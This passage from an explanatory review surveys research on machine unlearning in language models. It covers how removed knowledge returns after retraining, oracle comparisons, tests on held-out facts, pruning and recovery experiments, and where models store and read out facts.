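Here p is the probability the oracle gives a token, q is the probability the imitator gives it, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. If the oracle gives two tokens 0.5 each and the imitator gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is about 0.51. It is zero when the imitator's probabilities match the oracle's, and in these experiments it fell close to zero.

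Finally, the team fine-tuned the imitator and the oracle on Korean, or on multiplication and division, for 500 steps. The imitator relearned much faster than the oracle in both settings and at every learning rate they tried. They report the difference as learning curves rather than as a single ratio.

A further comparison shows where the head start came from. Lee and colleagues trained a second imitator on the same oracle's outputs, starting from random weights. This one relearned at about the oracle's speed. Both imitators had learned to give nearly the same outputs, so the difference must lie in what the original model's weights still contained. (The same finding underlies a method of removal, which trains a fresh network on the outputs of an unlearned one.)

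Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, had already described how a model's behaviour can change while the computation behind it survives. They took small transformers that counted how often a given letter occurs in a string and fine-tuned them to count a different one. The models mostly learned a small transformation, which the team calls a wrapper, on top of the old ability, and this made the ability seem lost. Pruning a few weights or neurons often undid the wrapper, and a few steps of training on the old task revived the ability. The imitator that began with the original weights probably also learned something like a wrapper.

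A model can therefore nearly match an oracle on every behavioural test and still need little retraining to relearn what it forgot, which limits what many evaluations of unlearning can establish. In *Spectral Unlearning*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) combine tests of memorisation, privacy and general usefulness into one score. Their best version of a 3-billion-parameter model scored 0.73, against 0.74 for a model trained without the forgotten data. Given the result from Lee and colleagues, this close match alone is no evidence of removal. Choi and colleagues tested relearning separately and report that their method reduces it.

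### Testing on facts left out of the retraining

Researchers don't need an oracle if the capability consists of separate facts. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, train a model to unlearn a set of facts, retrain it on some of them and test it on the others. They choose independent facts, so knowing some of them doesn't help in guessing the rest. The retraining data therefore can't teach the model the test answers, and if the model does much better than guessing, it must have had the information before retraining.

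Deeb and Roger start from a strict definition of removal. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. Imagine a world in which it was founded in 1949 and the training data gave that year instead. If unlearning has truly removed the fact, the model's weights should not differ in any predictable way between the two worlds. In the language of information theory, the mutual information between the unlearned weights U(θ) and the answer Y is zero:

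I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Nobody can compute this quantity for a large model, so the accuracy on the held-out facts serves as a rough substitute.

The main experiments used Llama 3 8B. Deeb and Roger divided each set of facts into five groups of 157, retrained the model on four and tested it on the fifth. The sets included the years of major twentieth-century events and exam questions from unrelated subjects. The model was made to unlearn the facts using plain sentences, but it was retrained and tested with multiple-choice questions, because unlearning should remove the fact itself and not just the model's ability to give it in one format.

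They tried three methods of unlearning. One raises the loss on the forget set and holds it down on the retain set. Another, called RMU, disturbs the model's internal activations when it reads forget-set text. The last trains the model on wrong answers. To score the result, they compared the unlearned model with the original after the same retraining:

recovery rate = held-out accuracy of the unlearned model ÷ held-out accuracy of the original

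For facts from the model's original training, the recovery rate was at least 88 percent with every method, as long as the unlearning had done little harm to other knowledge. Stronger unlearning didn't help much. Even when RMU was applied so heavily that accuracy on retained knowledge fell to 25 percent, no better than guessing among four options, the model relearned most of the forgotten years.

The recovery rate somewhat overstates how much survived, because guessing gets a quarter of the answers right. If the original model scored 80 percent, guessing would give a recovery rate of 31 percent. A recovery rate of 88 percent would then mean a score of about 70 percent, which is 83 percent of the way from guessing to the original score. This correction is small and doesn't change the conclusion.

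A more serious worry is that the retraining facts might help the model answer the test questions. To check this, Deeb and Roger assigned random birth years to invented names. They took a model that had never seen these birth years and retrained it on four fifths of them. It got at most 31.2 percent of the rest right, not far above guessing. They couldn't run the same check on real events, since no version of Llama 3 lacks that knowledge. The model may therefore have guessed some of the recovered years correctly from history it was never supposed to forget.

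Unlearning seemed to work in only one case, which also used the invented birthdays. Deeb and Roger first fine-tuned the model on the birthdays and then applied unlearning to remove them. With two of the three unlearning methods, the recovery rate stayed below 35 percent, which is about what complete removal would give if the original model scored around 90 percent. The rate remained high with the third method, RMU.

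In *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, Roger explains that the unlearned facts had seemed to come back in the first version of this experiment, but that its list contained duplicate names with different birthdays. A reviewer's comment led them to the error, and the recovery disappeared when they corrected it. The results for facts from the original training did not change.

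Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning adds facts in a superficial way that is easy to reverse, and they cite Jain and colleagues in support. If so, an experiment that inserts facts by fine-tuning and then removes them will make unlearning look more thorough than it is for knowledge from the original training. They tested only one set of inserted facts, which is too few to confirm this.

They also checked that the test can detect knowledge known to be present. They taught a model the birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, until it scored 98 percent. Then they froze those layers, so that what they had learned could not change, and unlearned some of the birthdays by training only the second half. Accuracy on the forgotten birthdays fell to 35 percent, while accuracy on other birthdays stayed at 82 percent. Retraining on some of the forgotten birthdays raised accuracy on the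 rest of them to 83 percent.

A low score on the test doesn't prove removal, because if a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, retraining on some facts might not uncover the others. The test also works only for facts. Researchers can't divide a skill like programming or speaking Korean into independent pieces and withhold one, so they still need an oracle for such skills.

Even a comparison with an oracle can mislead if a developer has deliberately made the model hard to fine-tune. Deeb and Roger point out that doing this can slow relearning without removing anything. Slow relearning is good evidence of removal only if it occurs under many training settings.

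### Retraining after pruning

The experiments described so far changed models by training them. In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) tested ablation, which might leave less of the removed ability behind, on several small models from 2019. They fine-tuned DistilBERT, which has 66 million weights, to find the names of people, places and organisations in news articles. Then they ranked its neurons by how differently each responded to place names and to other words, and zeroed the top half.

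They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the model's labels that are right) with recall (the share of real names it finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

After pruning, DistilBERT had a precision of 0.019 and a recall of 0.147, so its F1 score was 0.034. The team then retrained it on the same task, and did the same with DistilGPT2, a small relative of GPT-2. An epoch is one pass through the training data:

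| Model and neurons removed | Before pruning | After pruning | After 2 epochs | After 8 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, place-name neurons | 0.937 | 0.034 | 0.915 | 0.928 |
| DistilGPT2, place-name neurons | 0.434 | 0.385 | 0.454 | 0.507 |
| DistilGPT2, random neurons | 0.443 | 0.219 | 0.330 | 0.453 |

Lo and colleagues measured DistilBERT's seemingly dramatic recovery after two epochs of retraining, or about 30,000 sentences. That is a lot of training, since the model had needed only three epochs to learn the task originally. They didn't test the model earlier or train a pruned model that had never done the task, so we can't tell how much the original training sped up relearning, if at all. The result does show that half of DistilBERT's neurons are enough to do the task nearly as well as all of them.

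The results for DistilGPT2 are weaker still. Removing its place-name neurons lowered the score by only 0.049, while removing the same number at random lowered it by 0.224. The model recovered more slowly after random pruning. The simpler explanation is that random pruning did more damage, so the model had more to recover, but Lo and colleagues argue that the slower recovery shows something special about relearning concepts. In both cases the final score was higher than before pruning, which suggests that the model hadn't finished learning the task when they pruned it. They ran the random control only on DistilGPT2, so nobody knows how much of DistilBERT's collapse came from losing place-name neurons in particular.

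It is also unclear whether the pruned weights could change during retraining. The team describes pruning as multiplying the weights by a mask of zeros and ones, but doesn't state whether the mask stayed in place. A diagram of the retrained model shows the pruned neurons as inactive, which suggests that they stayed off. If so, other neurons must have taken over their function.

Lo and colleagues found that the neurons that responded strongly to place names were distributed differently across the layers after retraining. Before pruning, the last layer had the largest share of these neurons, at 22 percent. After retraining, its share was 9 percent, and a middle layer had the largest, at 20 percent. Part of this shift may be due to the pruning, which removed many of these neurons from the last layers.

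The neurons that took over had often responded to something similar before. One originally reacted to words such as "Bronze" and "Egyptian". After retraining, it reacted most strongly to "Maltese" and "Malaysian", but it still reacted to the two old words. Such overlap would give an ablated model a head start in relearning even if every neuron in the original circuit were gone. But an oracle might have much the same advantage, since it too would have neurons for related words.

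Later experiments removed the uncertainty about the mask by deleting components from the architecture. Siam, Tausif-Ul-Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Pruning*, took models specialised in mathematics or programming and deleted the MLP neurons that responded least to the speciality compared with everyday conversation and reading questions. They then fine-tuned the smaller models with LoRA for two epochs on about 7,000 examples. With about 35 percent of the neurons gone, the scores in percent were:

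| Model | Before | After deletion | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 7 billion weights | 94.5 | 57.9 | 73.8 |
| Mathematics, 1.5 billion weights | 84.0 | 22.4 | 51.3 |
| Programming, 7 billion weights | 85.4 | 43.3 | 68.3 |
| Programming, 1.5 billion weights | 62.8 | 6.7 | 31.1 |

The deleted neurons can't have grown back, so the whole recovery came from the remaining weights. But the recovery included more than programming and mathematics. After the deletion, 92 percent of the smaller programming model's outputs got stuck in endless repetition, compared with 1.5 percent after fine-tuning. The model may have kept more knowledge of programming than its score of 6.7 suggests and mainly relearned how to finish an answer.

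Siam and colleagues deleted the wrong neurons for testing removal, because they wanted to preserve the speciality. In a separate test, they deleted the 10 percent of neurons most specific to the task, and the models collapsed completely. They don't report retraining these models. Doing so, with an oracle for comparison, would come much closer to showing whether a capability can survive the loss of its main components.

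Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026), in *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, deleted between two and seven whole layers from each of four small models. All four nearly lost the ability to do school-level mathematics and function calling, which means writing a correctly formatted request to another program. The team then retrained each model on a mixture of examples, with answers written by the intact version of that model.

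After a million tokens of this training, function calling had recovered to between 54 and 97 percent of its original score. Mathematics had recovered to only 15 to 38 percent, and it reached 29 to 58 percent after 4.48 million tokens. The deletion may have removed mathematics more thoroughly, or mathematics may be harder for any model to learn, and nobody can tell which without an oracle. Function calling may have returned quickly because much of the damage was to the format. After the deletion, one model produced a readable request only 6 percent of the time.

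Dhoka and colleagues also show that a short test can easily underestimate relearning. They retrained each model on at most 300,000 tokens and used the results to predict how much mathematical ability would eventually return. For two models, the fitted curves levelled off after gains of 10 and 4 percent of the original score, but with longer training those models got back to 29 and 34 percent. A capability that shows no sign of returning after brief training may therefore just be slow to return.

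### Ten rounds of ablation

If retraining restores a capability through other components, researchers could ablate those too, and repeat until nothing is left to take over. Kapelko (2025) tried this in *Cyclic Ablation* with DistilGPT-2 and a fairly narrow form of deception, in which the model gives a false answer when the prompt asks for one. The data were 1,000 true and 1,000 false statements.

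To choose what to ablate, Kapelko used sparse autoencoders. These are small additional networks that describe a layer's activity as a combination of many "features", only a few of which are active at a time. Each feature received a score:

score = highest activation on false statements ÷ (average activation on true statements + ε)

where ε is a small constant. In each cycle, Kapelko ablated up to 50 of the highest-scoring features, fine-tuned the model for five epochs on false statements only, and then searched for new features to ablate.

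In each of ten cycles, the deception score fell sharply after ablation and returned to its old level or higher during the fine-tuning that followed. Over the same cycles, the model's perplexity on ordinary text rose from 41.5 to 56.5. Kapelko concludes that deception is spread across the network and intertwined with general language ability, so the model can always rebuild it but loses some of that ability each time.

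The experiment doesn't establish this. Fine-tuning on 1,000 false statements would teach almost any model to produce more of them, and the experiment had no oracle to show how quickly. The score also measures how strongly certain features respond to false statements, not how often the model gives false answers.

The rise in perplexity may also have a simpler cause. It happened mainly during fine-tuning, and a small model trained repeatedly on a narrow set of sentences tends to get worse at everything else. To rule this out, Kapelko would have needed to run the same fine-tuning without ablation. Kapelko does acknowledge the lack of a different control, which would ablate randomly chosen features.

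Kapelko first planned to block the same features in every cycle. But after the first round of fine-tuning, perplexity rose sharply to 120, apparently because the features no longer represented the same thing in the model. This agrees with Chen and colleagues' finding that circuits move during training. Anyone who wants to keep a capability switched off through repeated retraining would have to locate it again each time.

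### Which training data bring a capability back

Researchers can retrain a model on the data it was supposed to forget, on related data, or on unrelated data. Training on the forgotten data usually restores a capability fastest, but it would also teach the capability to a model that never had it. Recovery is much stronger evidence that the model had kept the answers when the retraining data doesn't contain them.

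Lin, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of Machine Unlearning for Vision-Language Models*, compared forgotten and unrelated data in a model that answers questions about images. They used several methods to make the model forget the faces of three celebrities while still recognising seven others, then retrained it on different shares of the forgotten photographs. For the least robust method, 1 percent of the photographs was enough to undo more than 80 percent of the forgetting. There were 500 photographs of each person, a fifth of them reserved for testing, so 1 percent is about a dozen pictures. With the most robust method, the forgetting lasted until the team used half of the photographs.

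A dozen pictures seem too few to teach a model three new faces, though the team didn't test this on a model that had never been trained on them. Retraining on up to 1,000 unrelated images, by contrast, didn't bring back the forgotten faces, and it made the model worse at recognising the faces it was meant to keep.

Related data lie between these extremes, and researchers had assumed that a shared topic made them effective. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, argue that shared wording matters more. They first re-examined an earlier benchmark in which texts on the same subject as the forgotten material had restored the most of it. The sets of texts differed in size, so some models had received more training steps than others. When the team gave every model the same number of steps and took its best result, the same-subject texts lost most of their advantage.

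The next experiment used TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 fictitious authors, to separate the effect of topic from that of wording. A model learned the whole set and then unlearned everything about ten of the authors. The test was whether it could still give those authors' full names. One retraining set contained other questions about the same ten authors, such as where they were born. Another contained questions in the same form as the test ("What is the full name of the author born in ...?"), but about different authors.

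To measure how alike two sentences are, the team counted the single-character changes that turn one into the other:

similarity = 1 − number of changes ÷ length of the longer sentence

The same-form questions had an average similarity of 0.45 to the test questions, compared with 0.23 for the same-author questions. Training on the same-form questions restored more of the forgotten names with all three unlearning methods. In one comparison, a few training steps on the same-form questions restored names that training on the same-author questions never restored.

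This is surprising because the same-author questions contain the forgotten names and the same-form questions don't. The model can't have learned the names from retraining on the same-form questions, so they must have remained in its weights. Yoon and colleagues in effect ran the test that Deeb and Roger had proposed, and the unlearned models failed it.

The team's explanation is that unlearning had mostly suppressed the wrong words. Every answer began with nearly the same phrase, such as "The full name of the author is", and unlearning raised the loss on these standard words much more than on the names themselves. The model had largely lost the ability to begin the sentence, so once retraining restored the opening, it produced the name as well.

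If this is right, unlearning with more varied questions should work better. The team had another model rephrase the forget set in many ways before the unlearning, which forced the method to act on the names. After 50 steps of unlearning on the rephrased set, retraining on the same-form questions brought back none of the forgotten names. The model also kept more of its other knowledge. But the model had learned the TOFU facts through fine-tuning, and Deeb and Roger's results with birthdays suggest that such facts may be unusually easy to remove.

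Similar wording doesn't explain all of the recovery. In a test on Harry Potter trivia, retraining on meaningless Latin filler text restored about as much performance as retraining on passages about Harry Potter. Yoon and colleagues point out that the filler and the passages were about equally similar to the test questions (0.18 and 0.19), but they measured similarity by counting changed characters, which is a crude way to compare English with mock Latin. They also scored answers in this test by how closely the wording matched the original model's, so a model could score higher by recovering only its usual phrasing, without remembering any more about the books.

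The type of data seems to make less difference after pruning. *The Fragility and Dynamics of LLM Pruning-Recovery Steps* (2026) compares retraining on general instructions, on text from one specialist domain, and on a mixture. The average score rose by 0.010 with general data, 0.009 with mixed data, and 0.005 with domain text. General data did slightly better even on tests from the specialist domain, and most of the improvement was in following instructions. A pruned model that can't follow instructions will fail a test on any subject, so retraining that leaves out the ablated subject can still raise the score on it.

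## Where the knowledge is stored and where it is read out

The models Yoon and colleagues tested gave forgotten names again after retraining that taught them only the form of the answer. This makes sense if a model holds a piece of knowledge in some components (its storage) and uses others (its readout) to turn it into an answer. An ablation that disables only the readout resembles a hemispherotomy.

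### How a model recalls a fact

In 2023, Nanda and colleagues studied how Pythia 2.8B, a fairly small open model, completes sentences such as "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The name takes up more than one token, so the earliest layers combine its parts into a single representation at the end of the name. MLP layers then look up facts about Jordan, including his sport, and add them to the residual stream at the same position. Later, attention heads copy the sport to the end of the sentence, and the remaining layers turn it into a high probability for the word "basketball".

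The MLP layers that look up the sport store the knowledge, and later components read it out by copying it and putting it into words. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) describes much the same process for facts in general. It also reports that attention layers often store links between subjects and their attributes in their weights, so the readout components can hold some knowledge too.

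Guo, Syed and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, found a similar pattern in three larger models, Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. Using data on 1,567 basketball, baseball and football players, they trained probes (simple classifiers) to predict each athlete's sport from a model's activations after a given layer. The probes' accuracy rose steeply between layers 2 and 7 in Gemma-7B and between layers 2 and 8 in the other two models. Some attention heads after layer 2 also affected how the models represented the sport, but the team counted only the MLP layers as storage.

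### Why a search based on outputs tends to find the readout

To locate a fact, researchers often use causal tracing. They run the model once on the normal prompt and save its activations. Then they run it again with random noise added to the name, so that it no longer gives the right answer. Finally, they repeat the noisy run with one saved activation put back and measure how much of the answer returns:

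tracing effect = P(right answer, name noised, one activation restored) − P(right answer, name noised)

In an example from *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), the model completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle". The probability of "Seattle" is 0.923 with the normal prompt and 0.001 with the noise. If restoring one activation raised the probability from 0.001 to 0.4, the tracing effect for that activation would be 0.399. Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate such effects faster.

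Both methods score a component by its effect on the final answer. Readout components tend to score highly because they act on the output directly and many facts pass through them. The lookup is more spread out, so any one part of it may have only a small effect. Guo and colleagues therefore expected these methods to select mostly readout components, and in Gemma-7B both favoured the later MLP layers.

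The tendency is weaker for causal tracing than for attribution patching. In Gemma-2-9B, causal tracing also highlighted some of the early layers. For 16 facts from CounterFact, a collection of short factual statements, causal tracing selected 36 percent of the lookup weights and 30 percent of the readout weights. Attribution patching selected only 9 percent of the lookup weights, but half of the weights in the readout's attention heads and 60 percent of those in its MLP layers.

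To find where a model stores a fact, researchers have to measure effects on something the model computes before the answer. For the facts about athletes, Guo and colleagues chose the layers where the probes' accuracy rose. CounterFact has too many possible answers for such probes, so they first identified the components that affect the output directly, then looked for the MLP layers that influence the answer through those components.

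Suppose an edit stops the attention heads from copying "basketball" after the words "plays the sport of". The early MLP layers still add that information at the end of the athlete's name. The answer to a multiple-choice question is a letter instead of a sport, so the model may use other heads to answer it, and these can still read the stored fact. Retraining can also repair the original route. If many facts share a readout, retraining on a few athletes may restore access to all of those facts, which would explain why models recover facts missing from the retraining data.

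The same reasoning applies to ablation. Kum and colleagues chose their coding region by estimating how much each weight affects the loss, which is computed from the model's outputs. The region may therefore contain more of the weights used to write code than of those that store knowledge about programming. But storage and readout may be harder to separate for a skill than for a fact.

### Bringing knowledge back with a different prompt

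A new prompt doesn't change a model's weights, so if it brings back an answer that it doesn't supply, the model must have kept the knowledge. Researchers can show this without an oracle model. Guo and colleagues cite earlier work in which rephrasing the question recovered edited facts. They also cite a study in which examples in the prompt brought back forbidden knowledge. That study is weaker evidence that the weights still held the knowledge, because the examples may have taught the model part of what it then did.

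In one of their own tests, Guo and colleagues trained models to stop naming the sport of any basketball player. Each version of the training could change only a certain set of components. They then asked for the sport again as a multiple-choice question, with football, baseball, basketball and golf as the options. The table gives the percentage of basketball players whose sport the model still got right:

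| Components that training could change | Original prompt | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Selected by attribution patching | 0.0 | 76.7 |
| Selected by causal tracing | 20.1 | 84.9 |
| Selected at random | 95.2 | 82.2 |
| All MLP layers | 0.0 | 27.9 |
| The whole model | 0.0 | 19.6 |
| The lookup layers | 0.2 | 11.0 |

After the components found by attribution patching were trained, the model never gave the right sport in the original format but still picked it from a list 77 percent of the time. The training had suppressed the answer for one kind of prompt. Training the lookup layers lowered the multiple-choice score to 11 percent, below the 25 percent expected from guessing.

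But training the whole model worked nearly as well, with a slightly lower score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge (59.5 percent against 61.3). The table is therefore stronger evidence against targeting the readout than for targeting the storage.

Editing the lookup layers had a clearer advantage when the goal was to assign a false sport to 16 or 64 randomly chosen athletes. In multiple-choice questions, models with edited lookup layers gave the false sport over 40 percentage points more often than the other models.

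Guo and colleagues also tried something closer to ablation, training a mask that sets some weights to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Masking weights selected by causal tracing or attribution patching took far fewer zeros than masking the lookup layers to stop the model from naming basketball in the original format. Only masks in the lookup layers also worked for multiple-choice questions. The smallest ablation that stops the model from giving an answer may therefore leave the knowledge in place. They report results for these masks on prompts and general knowledge, but not on retraining.

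### Retraining after an edit

The team did retrain the models they had taught to give false sports for athletes. They trained each model on the true sports of half the edited athletes, using LoRA with a rank of 512 on all the weight matrices, and tested it on the other half. The models recovered up to 63 percent of the forgotten sports after edits based on causal tracing, but about 20 percent after edits to the lookup layers.

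Guessing among three sports would give about 33 percent, so the result for the lookup layers shows no clear sign of surviving knowledge. But it doesn't prove that the knowledge was removed, because the edit had trained the model to give a false sport for each athlete. A model that still ranks the false sport higher can score below guessing even if it still stores the true one.

This was the only task in which they learned much from retraining. In another task, they had edited the models to output golf for every athlete in one sport. All the models regained 100 percent accuracy, but a model that relearns that half of the athletes play basketball can easily guess that the rest do too. With CounterFact, no model recovered more than 7 percent, whichever components the team had edited. Guo and colleagues think the retraining was too weak; it lasted only 20 steps. Another possibility is that CounterFact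 mixes kinds of fact that don't share a readout, so repairing the readout for some facts does little for others.

Even in the informative task, edits to the whole model, to all MLP layers and to randomly chosen components were competitive with edits to the lookup layers. As with the prompts, only the edits guided by output-based methods clearly did badly.

Probes gave similar results for what remained inside the models. Guo and colleagues trained new probes on athletes whose sports they had not edited, then applied them to the edited athletes. After edits based on causal tracing or attribution patching, the probes still found the true sport in the early layers, with peak accuracy close to 100 percent. They found it least often after edits to the lookup layers, which is partly to be expected because the team had used probes to choose those layers. In Gemma-2-9B, the probes found it about as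 rarely after the whole model was trained.

### The dispute over localisation

Hase and colleagues had already cast doubt on the idea that one should edit a fact where it is stored. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, completed correctly. They replaced each with a false one using ROME, which makes a small, targeted change to one MLP weight matrix. Edits at layer 6, the usual choice, achieved 99 percent of the largest possible rise in the false answer's probability, and edits at every other layer they tested except the last achieved more than 96 percent.

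Edits at layer 6 worked slightly less well for facts that causal tracing placed there (a correlation of −0.13), though they should have worked better if location mattered. Across all the layers, the choice of layer explained 94.7 percent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8 percent. When Hase and colleagues repeated the test with other editing methods and other goals, including erasing a fact without replacing it, the tracing results never explained more than another 3.2 percent.

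They suggest that many layers could store a fact, and that an edit in one layer can override what several others add to the residual stream. That would explain why ROME works at almost any layer. But they measured success by the model's answer, which an override can change whether or not the old fact is still stored. Guo and colleagues agree that causal tracing is a poor guide to where to edit, but they dispute that the same is true of every method for locating a fact.

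A search may also fail because the method missed the right weights. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, avoided this problem by choosing the location themselves. They trained two models, one with 7 billion weights and one with 8 billion, on 90 percent of TOFU, the set of questions about fictitious authors. They then taught the models the answers to the remaining 400 questions while changing only the output weights of a random 10 percent of the MLP neurons. Then they made the models unlearn those 400 answers, changing either the same neurons or a different 10 percent.

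Changing the right neurons worked no better than changing the wrong ones. The team measured how well each model forgot the 400 answers while keeping the rest, on a scale where higher is better. One common method scored 0.619 on the 8-billion-weight model when it changed the right neurons and 0.625 when it changed the wrong ones. None of the 16 differences across four unlearning methods, two models and two measures was statistically significant (every p-value was above 0.3).

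They then tried a more direct method, training the neurons to reproduce the MLP outputs of a model that had never learned the 400 answers. The wrong neurons could do this about as well as the right ones.

In the runs that changed the wrong neurons, the models appeared to forget the facts even though the weights that had learned them did not change. This is strong evidence that a developer can stop a model from giving an answer without changing the weights that store it. But because those weights were unchanged, the result can't show that location is irrelevant to removal. Lee, Hwang and colleagues measured forgetting from the models' outputs and did not test how quickly each version relearned.

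### Planting facts in known weights

In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) also planted facts in chosen weights, and they did try to bring them back. They continued pretraining two open models, OLMo2 1B and OLMo3 7B, on ordinary text mixed with the personal details of 1,200 invented people. They divided the people into six groups and gave each group its own random 5 percent of the eligible weights. Text about a group could change only that group's weights, while ordinary text could change all the weights. (The same kind of training can prepare a capability for later deletion.) With only 1 or 2 percent per group, the models didn't memorise the details reliably.

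Three of the groups supplied the forget set and the other three supplied the retain set, so the two kinds of fact were stored in different weights. The team tested four fields: email address, phone number, birth city and driver's licence number.

To measure how precisely an unlearning method targets the right weights, the researchers scored every weight by how much unlearning had changed it, or by how far the change had reversed the earlier training. The localisation score is the probability that a random weight from the forget groups has a higher score than a random weight from elsewhere. A method that changes weights indiscriminately gets 0.5, and one that targets them perfectly gets 1. For each method, they reported the result from whichever scoring rule did best.

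They compared three existing methods. AlphaEdit changes MLP matrices in a few early and middle layers. MemFlex uses gradients to choose which parts of the model to train. SimNPO trains the whole model to make the forgotten answers unlikely. A fourth method, OracleGrad, knows which weights hold the forget set and may change only those. (Despite its name, it is not an oracle model.) It simply raises the loss on the forget set and lowers it on the retain set. These are the results for email addresses in the smaller model:

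| Method | Localisation score | Forget set, tokens still right | Retain set, tokens right |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.500 | 63.2% | 58.8% |
| MemFlex | 0.500 | 36.8% | 98.0% |
| SimNPO | 0.515 | 17.7% | 100% |
| OracleGrad | 0.915 | 1.6% | 100% |

None of the ordinary methods did much better than changing weights at random. The scores for the other fields and the larger model were almost the same. OracleGrad probably fell short of 1 because some of the weights it could change hardly moved.

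Precision also limited the damage to other abilities. In the larger model, SimNPO reduced the MMLU score by 25 to 31 percentage points, depending on the field, while OracleGrad reduced it by at most 1.5.

Rewording the questions barely changed how much of the unlearned material the models reproduced. After SimNPO, for instance, the share of email tokens they got right went from 17.7 to 18.0 percent. A reworded question is still close to the one used in unlearning, so this is a milder test than Guo and colleagues' switch to multiple choice.

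### What leaked after fine-tuning

Boglioni and colleagues next fine-tuned the unlearned models on other people's details, which the models had memorised and nobody had tried to remove. They then counted how many of 100 forgotten people had their details leaked at least once in 200 attempts. For email addresses, the models unlearned with AlphaEdit and MemFlex leaked large parts of the forget set. Those unlearned with SimNPO leaked less, and those unlearned with OracleGrad leaked the least.

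For phone and licence numbers, however, SimNPO resisted the attack as well as OracleGrad did. MemFlex leaked no phone numbers from the larger model, although it had done badly elsewhere. The larger model generally leaked much less than the smaller one, but the team doesn't know whether it was more robust or their attack was too weak for it.

The attack used the team's earlier procedure for teaching the models to answer questions, which trains only the last two layers. No facts had been planted in those layers, so the fine-tuning could repair the readout but not rebuild the storage. This makes the attack a good test of whether the earlier layers still held the facts. Training all the layers might have brought back more of them.

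The localisation scores don't explain all of these results. SimNPO and AlphaEdit had nearly the same score, yet SimNPO leaked far fewer email addresses. AlphaEdit had also removed much less of the knowledge before the attack, so some of the addresses it leaked had never been unlearned.

The experiment also lacks the control that Lee, Hwang and colleagues used, which applies the same method to an equally large set of the wrong weights. OracleGrad differs from the other methods in how it trains as well as in where it acts. Retraining both versions of Lee, Hwang and colleagues' models would test more cleanly whether location matters.

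Some facts seem hard to remove whatever the method. In one test, SimNPO and OracleGrad leaked the driver's licence details of exactly the same people. *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) links differences in how hard facts are to unlearn to the circuits behind them. In TOFU, easy facts relied on short paths through the early and middle layers, while difficult ones relied on longer paths that ran closer to the output. When the team built a forget set from facts with the difficult kind of circuit, the average unlearning score fell from 57.8 to 43.7. With the easy kind, it rose to 61.1. These scores come from the models' outputs straight after unlearning, so they show which facts are hard to suppress, and these may not be the hardest to remove.

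### What planted facts can settle

LACUNA shows that if a developer knows which weights hold a set of facts, and those weights hold little else, even a crude method can remove most of the facts' influence on the model's answers with little harm to its other abilities. The paper also shows that current methods can score well on tests of forgetting while changing mostly the wrong weights.

Knowledge learned in ordinary training may not have such a location. Every example can change every weight, so facts to forget and facts to keep may share many of them. Boglioni and colleagues kept the two sets of facts separate from the beginning, which let OracleGrad strongly target the facts to forget without harming the rest. They acknowledge that knowledge in dense models may not always be very localised.

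Researchers also can't easily check where a model stores a real fact. If they treat one localisation method's answer as correct and test another method against it, they learn only whether the two agree. Guo and colleagues' results are useful here because they come from facts the models learned in ordinary pretraining. The results suggest that knowing roughly where a fact is stored helps, mainly because developers can then avoid targeting the readout. But the evidence from retraining comes from a single task about athletes and sports.

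### What ordinary unlearning leaves behind

If unlearning mostly changes the wrong weights, something in those changes must still stop the answer from appearing. Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, argue that unlearning trains some neurons to oppose the answer. They estimate each neuron's contribution to an answer by multiplying its activation h by the gradient of the answer's probability P:

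contribution = h × ∂P/∂h

A positive contribution supports the answer and a negative one opposes it. Suppose a neuron contributes +0.4 to the answer "basketball". Unlearning could reduce this to zero, or it could leave the neuron unchanged and train another to contribute −0.4. The net contribution would be zero either way, but in the second case retraining only has to disturb the opposing neuron to bring the answer back.

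Yang and colleagues studied facts about celebrities in the 3-billion-weight version of Llama 3.2. With most of the unlearning methods they tried, negative contributions grew much more than positive ones shrank. Their formula for these contributions extrapolates from tiny changes in activation, so it only roughly estimates what a neuron does. But the finding fits research on self-repair, which found neurons in intact models that already cancel part of an answer.

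As a further test, they added a penalty that discourages negative contributions from growing. If opposing neurons make unlearning fragile, the penalty should make it last longer. They retrained the models on a tenth of the forget set and tested them on other forgotten facts, all of which the models had got wrong before retraining. Llama got 48 percent right without the penalty and 15 percent with it. In Qwen 2.5, another model with 3 billion weights, the penalty reduced the figure from 28 to 5 percent.

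Training on 1,000 general instructions that included none of the forgotten facts also brought some answers back. Llama got 33 percent right without the penalty and 13 percent with it. Random guessing would get about 33 percent right on these questions, so this result is weaker evidence that the knowledge returned.

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, study whole patterns of activity instead of single neurons. A layer's activations can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Principal component analysis finds the directions in which these points vary most from one text to another. In Llama-3.1-8B, a few dominant components account for most of the variation, and many minor ones account for the rest.

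Unlearning mainly changed the activations along the dominant components. Retraining then reversed these changes, often by more than 90 percent, while it reversed much less of the change along the minor components. Xiao and colleagues derive an approximate formula for this from a simplified model of training:

recovery ≈ 1 − exp(−c × variance × steps)

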